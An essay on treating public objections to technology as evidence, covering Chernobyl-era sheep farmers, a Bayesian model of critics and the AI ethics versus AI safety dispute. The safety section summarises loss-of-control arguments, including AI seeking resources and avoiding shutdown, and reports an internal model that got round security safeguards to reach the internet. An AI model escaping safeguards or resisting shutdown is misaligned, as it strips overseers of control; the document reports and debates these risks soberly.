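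Bauer paid more attention to the effects of resistance than to people's reasons for it. *Appeasing the Luddites*, a 1996 review of the book in Times Higher Education, found the pain analogy too rigid and complained about this imbalance. The complaint has some force, because officials can't work out what to fix unless they know why people object.

Resistance does seem to have worked as a signal in a case Bauer studied. *Resistance to change*, his 1991 study, used interviews and documents to follow an office-automation project for three years. Resistance directed managers' attention to problems with the hardware, the software and the organisation itself. Users were generally sceptical of the system at first but came to accept it critically. They also came to judge it by more criteria, and ease of use became more important to them. A survey in the first month might well have classified them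 as blanket resisters. This was a single project, and some users may have softened because they got used to the machines. Bauer's thesis, also called *Resistance to Change*, makes a similar argument about a software project at a Swiss bank.

Opposition can also arrive late. Bauer used the dates of the first innovations and later press coverage to estimate that public controversy in Europe followed nuclear power after about 20 years, information technology after 12 to 15 years and biotechnology after 8 to 10 years. The delay was shrinking, but even eight years is long enough for a company to build factories and for customers to come to depend on its products.

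### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

The best-known case for treating objections as evidence concerns hill sheep farmers in the Lake District, in north-west England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Britain. The farmers depended on selling their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the valley grass ran out. The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues later interviewed them, and his paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes how the farmers and the government's scientists came to distrust each other.

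At first, scientists and ministers said that the fallout would have no significant effects. But on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in samples of local lamb, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026). The official limit was 1,000. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

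The three-week forecast had a reasonable basis. Lambs excrete caesium, and the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall below the limit in about a week if it ate clean grass.

The scientists assumed that the grass would soon be clean because they were relying on research into lowland clay. Clay binds caesium, so plants can't take it up. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. The grass absorbed it, the lambs ate the grass, and the contamination continued. In July the government made the ban indefinite but reduced the area it covered. The restrictions initially covered more than 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom and over 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock. The government lifted the last of them on 1 June 2012.

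The farmers could not have corrected the soil chemistry, and nothing in Wynne's account suggests they tried. Some ecologists told his team they had warned the government, which ignored them. But the official advice also depended on how hill farms work, and here the farmers knew more than the scientists. The scientists advised them to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley pasture. The farmers knew that valley grass was so scarce that extra sheep would soon strip it bare and jeopardise the next year's lambs as well. Some farmers who waited as advised lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the required period. One official expected contamination to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder, such as straw, but a farmer told the interviewers he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

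The clearest test of the farmers' knowledge was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. The scientists spread different amounts of it on plots of hillside, fenced sheep into each plot and planned to compare them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a hostile Times Higher Education review of later work in this tradition, still accepted that the scientists had used a false model of the soil and ignored the farmers' advice about the experiment.

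The bentonite objection is unusually good evidence because the farmers made a specific prediction in advance, gave a reason for it and turned out to be right. Their suspicions about Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex, are harder to judge. The area where contamination persisted formed a crescent almost centred on the site, and many farmers believed that the caesium came from there. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. They presented this as conclusive, but later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. So the scientists were overconfident, and the farmers who thought none of the caesium came from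 Chernobyl were also wrong.

When Wynne's team asked the farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the secrecy that had followed the 1957 fire. The interviewers at first thought the farmers hadn't answered the question. Later they realised that the farmers couldn't check the claim, so they were judging it by the record of the people making it. The farmers had also asked the ministry for measurements taken on the hilltops before Chernobyl. The ministry referred them first to a document with only later data, and then to measurements from the coast. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, until the official tested them again and got the number down to three.

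Wynne concludes that trust in science depends on social relationships and on people's sense of who they are. The scientists' certainty and standard procedures implied that the farmers' skill was worthless, and the farmers resented it. This plausibly explains the anger, but it is less useful to an official deciding which of the farmers' claims to believe, since people can resent an expert who is right.

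In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) argue that the farmers were specialists without certificates, and that the dispute was between two groups of experts. They think many readers have wrongly taken the case to show scientific expertise among the general public. To separate expertise from the right to a say, they imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained an owner's right to be heard, but only the farmers would have known about sheep.

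This distinction matters for the sociologists' view because an objection can be a report from someone with relevant knowledge, a claim by someone whose interests are at stake, or both. If the financiers had objected to the bentonite trial, the ministry might have owed them a hearing, but it would have learned nothing about how fenced sheep behave.

### Judging one use at a time

The farmers' judgments varied from case to case. After the 1957 fire, those near the site poured away contaminated milk for weeks without open hostility to the nuclear industry, and in 1977 most local farmers stayed out of a public inquiry into a major expansion of the site. After Chernobyl, as Nisbet recounts, they widely accepted surveys that could release a farm from the restrictions, because the surveys offered a way back to normal work. Wynne warns that people who say nothing in public may still have private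 doubts. Even so, the farmers' record looks very different from that of people who oppose anything nuclear.

Some Amish communities in the United States have a procedure for this kind of selectivity. Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) draws on the writer Kevin Kelly to explain that the Amish don't reject modern technology as such, though outsiders often assume they do because they avoid cars and household electricity. Church elders discuss how a new technology is likely to affect family, community and spiritual life, and the community may try it under restrictions. Many Amish use telephones but keep them in sheds outside, where a call can't interrupt dinner. When mobile phones appeared, some communities allowed them only in buggies. Amish furniture workshops run sophisticated pneumatic tools.

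The Amish accept a telephone in a shed but not in the kitchen, which shows that they object to a particular use of it. Outsiders can learn from this that the elders expect a phone in the home to disrupt family life, a claim that a family of any faith could consider. The rule isn't evidence about whether phones are dangerous in some other way, because the elders were not asking that.

People can object to some uses and not others only if they are offered a choice between them. Bauer points out that a household can use a computer for a few tasks or for nearly everything, whereas a decision about nuclear power is usually yes or no. Blanket opposition may therefore depend as much on the options people are given as on their own views. Bauer thinks the Luddites, too, opposed a particular way of using machines.

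Disputes about AI have moved away from specific uses. For *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) consulted experts in Britain, France, Germany and Canada about AI controversies between 2012 and 2022. Earlier disputes usually arose from a particular application in a particular setting, such as image recognition or a recommendation algorithm. Disputes about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, touched on many topics but were only loosely connected to each. The researchers think the earlier kind is more useful to democratic government because it tends to involve organised groups with something definite at stake. For the same reason, it is probably more useful as evidence. A nurse who objects to one scheduling tool, for example, has usually seen that tool at work.

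### How much an objection should change a decision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the sociologists' claim exact. Let *p* be the share of deployments that turn out harmful. Let *h* be the share of harmful deployments to which a critic objects, and *f* the share of harmless ones. After the critic objects, the probability that the deployment is harmful is:

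P(harm | objection) = (*h* × *p*) / (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In a hypothetical city, 20% of AI deployments are harmful, and a selective critic objects to 70% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 deployments, she objects to 14 of the 20 that are harmful and 8 of the 80 that are harmless. So 14 of her 22 objections are correct, and a deployment she objects to has about a 64% chance of being harmful, compared with 20% for deployments overall.

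A blanket critic objects to 95% of both harmful and harmless deployments. He correctly objects to 19 of the 20 harmful ones, more than the selective critic does, but he also objects to 76 of the 80 harmless ones. Only 19 of his 95 objections are correct, or 20%, which is the same as the share of all the city's deployments that are harmful.

The two critics differ in their likelihood ratio, *h* divided by *f*, which measures how much more often a critic objects to harmful deployments than to harmless ones. The selective critic's ratio is 7 and the blanket critic's is 1.

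Whether an objection should change the decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose that a harmful deployment hurts the city twice as much as a harmless one benefits it. If the benefit is one unit, deploying is worth (1 − *P*) − 2*P* units on average, where *P* is the probability of harm. This is negative when *P* is above one in three, so the city should then hold back. By this rule, it should hold back when the selective critic objects and ignore the blanket critic.

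Suppose an official wrongly believes the selective critic objects to 60% of harmless deployments, perhaps because he remembers her objections and forgets the many times she didn't object. He calculates that the probability of harm is about 23% and deploys.

| Critic | Objects to harmful deployments | Objects to harmless deployments | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm after objection | Decision |
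|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% | Hold back |
| Selective, as the official sees her | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 23% | Deploy |
| Blanket | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% | Deploy |

The official discounts the selective critic by giving her objections less weight than her record warrants. The city can ignore the blanket critic's verdict without discounting him, because his record warrants no weight. Anyone who accuses an institution of discounting its critics therefore has to show that their objections had been a better guide than the institution assumed, not just that it didn't listen to them.

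If the city deploys everything, 100 deployments bring 80 units of gain and 40 of loss, for a net gain of 40. If it holds back whenever the selective critic objects, it goes ahead with 72 harmless deployments and 6 harmful ones, for a net gain of 60. By mistaking her for a blanket critic, the official reduces the city's net gain by 20 units.

The opposite mistake is even worse in this example. A city that mistakes the blanket critic for a selective one holds back 95 deployments out of 100 and ends up with 2 units instead of 40. So people who worry about obstruction have a point, and the example gives no general reason to defer to critics. However, the city can more easily discover that it was wrong to overrule the selective critic, because it can watch what happens, and a record of overruled objections would show that most of them were right. If it obeys the blanket critic, it never sees how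 the cancelled deployments would have gone.

A critic's silence can also be evidence. When the selective critic examines a deployment and does not object, the probability of harm falls from 20% to about 8%. This inference holds only if she would have voiced any objection she had. Wynne found that farmers who privately blamed Sellafield refused to say so in media interviews, partly because their relatives and neighbours worked there, so an official would have been wrong to take their silence for agreement.

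A second selective critic with the same record adds a great deal of evidence if she is independent, meaning that she is no more likely to object to a harmful deployment when the first critic has objected, and likewise for a harmless one. If both object, the probability of harm rises to about 92%. If the second critic looks at the same deployment and does not object, the probability falls to about 37%, just above the threshold.

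If the second critic instead copies the first, she objects whenever the first does, whether or not the deployment is harmful, so her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 64%. Ten thousand signatures on one template letter may show how many people care, but they may be little better evidence of a fault in the system than the letter alone. Most critics fall between independence and copying, because they read the same newspapers but see different things in their jobs.

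### What a blanket critic can still contribute

When someone opposes every use of AI, their opposition to a particular use carries no information about it, but their reasons may. Suppose a retired doctor opposes every AI system her local hospital proposes. She writes that the supplier of one system tested it only on adults, although the hospital also treats children. The hospital could have predicted her opposition but not this reason for it. It can ask the supplier, and if she is right, the gap in the testing matters as much as if an enthusiast had found it.

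The quality of such reasons can itself be evidence. Someone determined to object will use the best argument available. If a system is badly tested, the critic can point to specific faults, but if it is well tested, she may have only general complaints about machines in medicine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the doctor names a specific, checkable fault in 60% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. A letter that names such a fault then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of harm from 20% to 60%, even before anyone checks the claim. Once someone has checked it, the hospital should rely on the result and not on guesses about her motives.

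Psychologists have found that moral opponents of AI often give practical reasons for their opposition. Even if the feeling came first, that doesn't settle whether the reasons are true. A colleague who moves from complaints about AI's water use to complaints about its mistakes may have a closed mind and still be right about the mistakes.

But a blanket critic can make allegations faster than a hospital's small safety team can investigate them, and has no incentive to mention what the system does well. The team might reasonably start with allegations that are specific, serious and easy to check. It should be wary of a critic whose earlier allegations have mostly proved false, because the reasons that critic gives have then been unreliable too.

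### Interests, false beliefs and missing numbers

Many people object to a technology because it threatens their income. Bauer notes that economists tend to attribute resistance to the vested interests of people who have invested in old skills, ideas and machinery. If radiologists oppose accurate and inaccurate scanning software equally because both threaten their jobs, their opposition is not evidence of whether a particular product is accurate.

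But an objection from someone with a stake in the outcome can still be informative. It is evidence of harm if the person objects more often when a system is harmful, and people with a stake often have both the knowledge to spot a fault and a reason to look for one. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which analyses specific disputes over AI systems, finds that unions and professional associations often challenge a deployment before it has caused any immediate harm, to defend labour standards and professional norms. Such a challenge may protect members' jobs and also contain an accurate account of what the job involves. The same test applies to supporters. If a supplier recommends its product to every customer, suitable or not, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so is no evidence that the product suits a particular customer.

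An objection that runs against the objector's interest deserves extra attention. Many of the farmers believed in long-standing contamination from Sellafield, even though a reputation for radioactive lamb could have destroyed their market. This makes it less likely that they were simply saying what suited them, although they could still have been wrong about the source.

People can also object because they believe something false. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that vague talk about AI feeds resistance, and they recommend better technical literacy as part of the remedy. Collins and Evans give two examples from 1984 in which a vivid demonstration misled the public. In England, the electricity authority crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask. The flask survived, and the authority invited viewers to conclude that its method of transport was safe. Experts pointed out that the organisers had removed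 the wheels from the flask's wagon and left no track beyond the point of impact, and that the presence of either could have made the damage worse. In California, government agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel that was supposed to reduce fires. Viewers saw a huge fire and concluded that the fuel had failed. According to experts, the crash had been more severe than planned, and some passengers could have escaped.

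Misinformation makes a critic's objection weaker evidence and also makes critics less independent. If a thousand people object because they read the same false article, officials should count them roughly as one badly informed critic. However, officials can't assume that correct information will end the dispute. Bauer calls the hope of "debiasing" the public naive, because people who start from different assumptions and face different consequences can draw different conclusions from the same facts. A confident official correction can also be wrong, as in the Lake District.

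A more technical difficulty is that no city has a reliable figure for the share of its AI deployments that are harmful, let alone for how often each critic objects to harmless ones. But neither figure needs to be exact. With the same stakes, an objection from the selective critic should change the decision whenever the share of harmful deployments is between about 7% and 33%. Below that range, the probability of harm stays under one in three even after she objects, and above it, the city should hold back even before she objects. If 20% of deployments are harmful, any likelihood ratio above 2 is enough, so a critic who objects to 70% of harmful deployments could object to almost 35% of harmless ones and her objection should still change the decision.

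The second gap is more serious because it affects the sociologists' own evidence. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers need to know how often people objected to projects that turned out well, and how often they stayed silent about projects that turned out badly. Scholars rarely write about objections to projects that turned out well. Wynne's case therefore shows that an objection can contain expert knowledge that officials lack, but not how often this happens. An institution could begin to fill the gap by recording each objection and its stated reason before deciding, then checking a year or two later what happened, though it would still learn little about the projects it cancelled.

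Finally, people disagree about what counts as harm, and Bayes' rule can't settle that. An Amish elder may regard a telephone in the kitchen as harmful because it interrupts family meals, while a telephone company counts the same calls as a benefit. The critic's likelihood ratio therefore depends on whose definition the city uses. A union's ratio might be close to 1 for harm to patients but very high for lost jobs. It makes sense to specify the harm in question and estimate the critic's reliability for that harm alone.

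Some people who object are reporting a harm they experience directly. Residents who dislike being filmed on their own street are describing one of the cameras' effects, and a resident who opposes all AI can describe it as truthfully as anyone else. The town still has to decide how much their discomfort should count against whatever the cameras achieve.

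## The dispute over priorities between AI ethics and AI safety

A critic's reliability depends on which harms count, and the AI ethics and AI safety communities count different ones. Their disagreement became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies strongly criticized it. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), these critics thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already causing.

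Bristow and colleagues warn that the two camps are partly caricatures, since many people hold views from both. The division still matters for objections to deployment because the camps tend to object to different things. Ethics-focused researchers usually object to what a particular hospital or police force will do with a system, while safety-focused researchers more often object to a model's existence or release, whoever uses it.

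### Harm where systems meet institutions

Ethics-focused researchers think much of the harm from AI comes from what institutions do with a system's output. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to look for fraud among 100,000 claimants, and it wrongly flags 1,000 of them. If an official reads each file before acting, those people may never notice, but if the office stops payments automatically, they may miss their rent. Testing the program would not reveal this difference, because it makes the same errors in both cases.

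They conclude that the people affected should have a say. Claimants and front-line staff know what happens after the program flags someone, and claimants also suffer the consequences. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues extend the argument to the industry's goals, objecting that the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly criticizes fears of extinction, which it associates with wealthy parties in the global North. Digital technology has already harmed people elsewhere, for example through online misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

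An older ethics-focused argument is that many systems don't work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues collected cases in which deployed systems had failed. Some vendors had sold software for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Other systems contained engineering mistakes, failed only once people began to use them, or did much less than the vendor had promised. Raji and colleagues complained that even critics often accepted vendors' claims that their systems worked. For example, an ethicist might debate whether a hiring tool was fair to women without asking whether it could identify good employees at all.

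Progress since 2022 has considerably weakened this argument for general-purpose models, and critics can no longer assume that a new system fails at its basic task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that AI will transform society quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

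But a more capable model still can't read criminality from a face, because the face doesn't contain the information. Better models also do little about failures that begin after deployment. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a sepsis prediction program that performed well when its maker, Epic, validated it and far worse in hospitals. And a manager who has seen an excellent chatbot may be more likely to believe an exaggerated claim about an unrelated product. So Raji and colleagues' practical advice, to demand proof that a system works before arguing about its ethics, has held up better than their premise.

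The most sweeping ethics-focused objection is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things a person can. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that a system intended for everything can't be tested the way a bridge is tested against the load it must carry, because it has no specification. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Separately, they argue that much of the motivation for AGI comes from a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. "TESCREAL" is an acronym of the movements' names.

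The engineering argument is the stronger of the two. It does not depend on anyone's motives, and safety researchers also complain that they lack good ways to assess the most capable models. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) offers related criticism without the historical argument, noting that researchers dispute the concepts of intelligence and generality on which AGI depends. The historical argument may explain why some people find AGI attractive, but an idea with disreputable origins can still be correct. The argument also can't show that a particular engineer shares the views of the people who originated the idea.

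### Refusal as a position

Some ethics-focused researchers think people should refuse certain uses of AI outright instead of trying to improve them. Face recognition is a common example. If a system misidentifies Black people more often than others, making it more accurate would reduce those errors but may also help a police force that mistreats them.

Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, studied refusal by interviewing 15 queer artists in the United States. The paper opens with a painting that Keith Haring deliberately left incomplete to represent the way AIDS cut lives short. In late 2023, someone posted on social media a version that generative AI had "finished", and many people were outraged. A more skilful completion would hardly have placated them, because the painting's meaning depended on its being unfinished.

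The artists valued art partly for forming relationships and preserving a community's memory, and they felt that generative AI was made and used without regard for either. Taylor and colleagues place the artists' refusal among a wider range of tactics. Some writers of fan fiction have removed their stories from public sites to keep companies from training models on them. Others have tried to spoil the training data by posting sexually explicit stories. Moderators of online art forums have restricted AI-generated images, and film workers went on strike in 2023. Refusing can have serious consequences, since some employers now require their staff to use generative AI.

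These artists varied in how far they refused generative AI. Eight never used it, six used it rarely and one used it sometimes. Nine disliked or strongly disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Some of the neutral artists saw possibilities in surreal image models. The artists mostly used "generative AI" to mean systems that produce text or pictures from a written prompt, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The researchers recruited volunteers on Reddit and Twitter, so the counts don't measure how common these views are among artists. The responses still show that a person can reject a technology for their own work without condemning every use of it.

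People who refuse may also have conditions they haven't stated. An artist who objects because a company took her drawings without asking might accept a licence and a fee, but these won't satisfy her if she objects because she thinks a picture should come from someone who belongs to the community it depicts. If she says only "no", the company can't tell which objection she has without asking.

The main problem with refusal is that it can restrict other people. Taylor and colleagues cite research on disabled artists who use generative AI to work in media they couldn't use before. A forum that bans AI images protects some artists but excludes others. A rule for everybody needs much more justification than an artist's decision about her own drawings.

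### The case for putting loss of control first

Safety-focused researchers worry that people may build AI they can't control. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, defends this concern in the book chapter *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (Häggström, 2026), which attributes most of the conflict between the fields to misunderstanding. He sets out the underlying argument in an earlier draft of the same title (Häggström, 2024).

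The first premise is that engineers can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power. Evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error, so it would be strange if the human brain were the best possible. The second premise is that this could happen fairly soon. The third is that such a machine may pursue goals very different from ours unless its builders manage to give it the right ones. Häggström supports this with two theses. The first is that almost any goal is compatible with great intelligence. The second is that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, are useful for almost any goal, so a machine could come into conflict with people without hating them.

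Häggström admits that these theses are not proved as a theorem is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that AI will seek power, and concludes that a stronger argument is needed to justify the attention governments give to existential risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that 60 years of AI research have produced none of the phenomena that would precede a catastrophe, including strategic misalignment and AI that improves itself, and that this should make people more sceptical.

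That inference is weak, because for most of those 60 years no system was capable enough to show such behaviour. The claim that nothing of the kind has appeared has also quickly become outdated. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The incident shows that a model can get past its developer's restrictions in practice, but not that the model had a lasting goal of its own.

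Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 5%, which is lower than the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A research programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would save 400,000 lives on average, which few projects in AI ethics could match. But if the chance is one in ten million, the same programme would save less than one life on average. The thousandth is also a guess, because nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment research removes.

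This calculation counts only people now alive. Safety advocates have often relied on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, and many of their critics find that view repellent. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has become less keen to use it in public. He thinks it is simpler to point out that AI might kill us and the people we love within years. He also thinks talk of distant generations can make the danger sound less urgent.

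Safety-focused researchers also argue that few people work on AI safety, so an extra researcher makes more difference there than in a crowded field. This argument was more persuasive when the field was tiny. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and is moving more than 100 others. AI ethics researchers think their own field is the neglected one. Bristow and colleagues describe these researchers' complaint that existential risk gets more than its share of money and political access, a claim that people in alignment dispute.

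A related argument is that courts and regulators already exist to deal with present harms, while no court could compensate anyone after an extinction. In copyright, many cases have reached the courts. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who brought the first of the lawsuits over generative AI's training data, counts 142 of them in the United States in *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026). But a court can act only if someone knows they have been harmed and can afford to sue, and a job applicant rarely learns that software ranked her last. Cases can also fail, and in September 2026 the US government filed a statement supporting the AI companies' position that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

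Safety-focused researchers also complain that some of their critics badly underestimated AI. They remember people dismissing large language models as "spicy autocorrect", and Häggström recalls a 2023 debate in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called existential risk "just science fiction". He replies that someone in 2017 would have said the same about GPT-4. Some critics have since partly changed their views. Butterick still thinks stories about rogue AI designing a supervirus are unhelpful for making policy, but he now calls it plausible that AI could hack its way out of its container.

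A critic who was wrong about AI capabilities deserves less trust when she next predicts them. Her mistake is a much weaker reason to doubt her claim that a benefits office stops payments too soon, because judging that takes a different kind of knowledge.

Some safety-focused researchers now want much more than additional research. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He doesn't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

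### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

The most common ethics-focused complaint about AI safety is that it distracts people. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*. Häggström expected each side to accuse the other of taking attention, but found that almost all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics. This doesn't show that safety-focused researchers take ethics-focused work seriously, since they could ignore it without asking anyone to stop.

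*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the complaint into separate claims by the effect that talk of extinction is supposed to have, such as increasing hype and investment or letting companies steer public debate towards the future. For each effect, one has to ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Investment in AI could rise for another reason, for instance because customers like the products. Companies also worry publicly about immediate harms, because those can damage their brands.

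Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

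Participants then rated various outcomes. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted P value accounts for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value under 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

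| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
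| Impact if they occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences, a fall in the second study, is in the direction that the distraction claim predicts. It is the largest on the ten-point scale and narrowly missed the significance threshold, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But the third study found no such fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true difference probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the second study's. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms from AI as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. These headlines probably don't make people care less about bias or job losses.

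Hoes and Gilardi's main test of distraction uses ratings, and people can give high ratings to as many dangers as they like. A foundation can't give the same money to two researchers, so a forced ranking would have been closer to the choice it faces. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two studies but didn't use them for the main test. They also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, so their results don't show what years of such coverage would do. Above all, they studied members of the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise, institutional agendas and the attention of regulators.

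Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

Existential risk has attracted institutional attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* lists the international summit that Britain convened in 2023, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a safety bill that passed California's legislature before the governor vetoed it. These examples don't show that anyone took money or time from other work. Häggström argues that if governments have a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, AI safety can gain attention only if AI ethics loses it, but if alarm about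 extinction leads them to give AI more attention overall, ethics may gain as well. He cites evidence that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023 after the open letter and other warnings, but acknowledges that too many other factors could explain the rise to allow strong conclusions about its cause.

Researchers could test the institutional version of the distraction claim by tracking funders and parliamentary committees to see whether those that took up existential risk then did less about discrimination or labour than similar ones that didn't. For now, the claim looks mostly wrong about public opinion and unproven about institutions.

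Safety campaigners may have their own reasons to discuss present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Where the demands overlap

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic placed several restrictions on itself, which press coverage sometimes treated as one. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says this pause is meant to let safety and security keep up with development. The company will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable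 ones.

The release pause is itself a conditional objection to deployment. Anthropic objects to general release until filters improve, because people could misuse the models. It accepts that a model can be worth building and still be unfit for general release, as critics of particular deployments have long argued. The pause gives officials a reason to doubt that only people hostile to technology ask for a system to be held back, since one of the leading developers did so.

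An obvious weakness of the pause is that the company decides for itself when its filters are good enough. A town would seem naive if it accepted the same arrangement from the builder of a data centre. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may simply have liked a careful company, so the rise doesn't show that the pause was a pretext, but it makes the pause weaker evidence of sacrifice than a fall would have.

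Amodei wants laws as well as voluntary measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how far AI can speed up its own development, and controls on the overall pace of progress. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him calling for a block on the "training or deployment" of models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. Lotz adds that Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter rules than a federal law. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), lists serious economic disruption as a risk to address, along with loss of control and misuse.

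Bristow and colleagues found in 2024 that the AI ethics and AI safety camps both did not trust companies to police themselves, wanted impact assessments and supported many of the same policies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds similar overlap in technical work. Ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to know why a model produced a given output.

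Safety-focused activists have also protested. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

The overlap is smaller than the shared vocabulary suggests. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so they would presumably not cover the benefits office's fraud program, which could be a simple statistical model from 2015. His release pause would also still let Anthropic use its new models itself. That seems sensible to someone worried mainly about misuse, but someone who shares Siddarth and colleagues' worry about an engineering elite would see it as leaving the most powerful tools with people who already have too much power.

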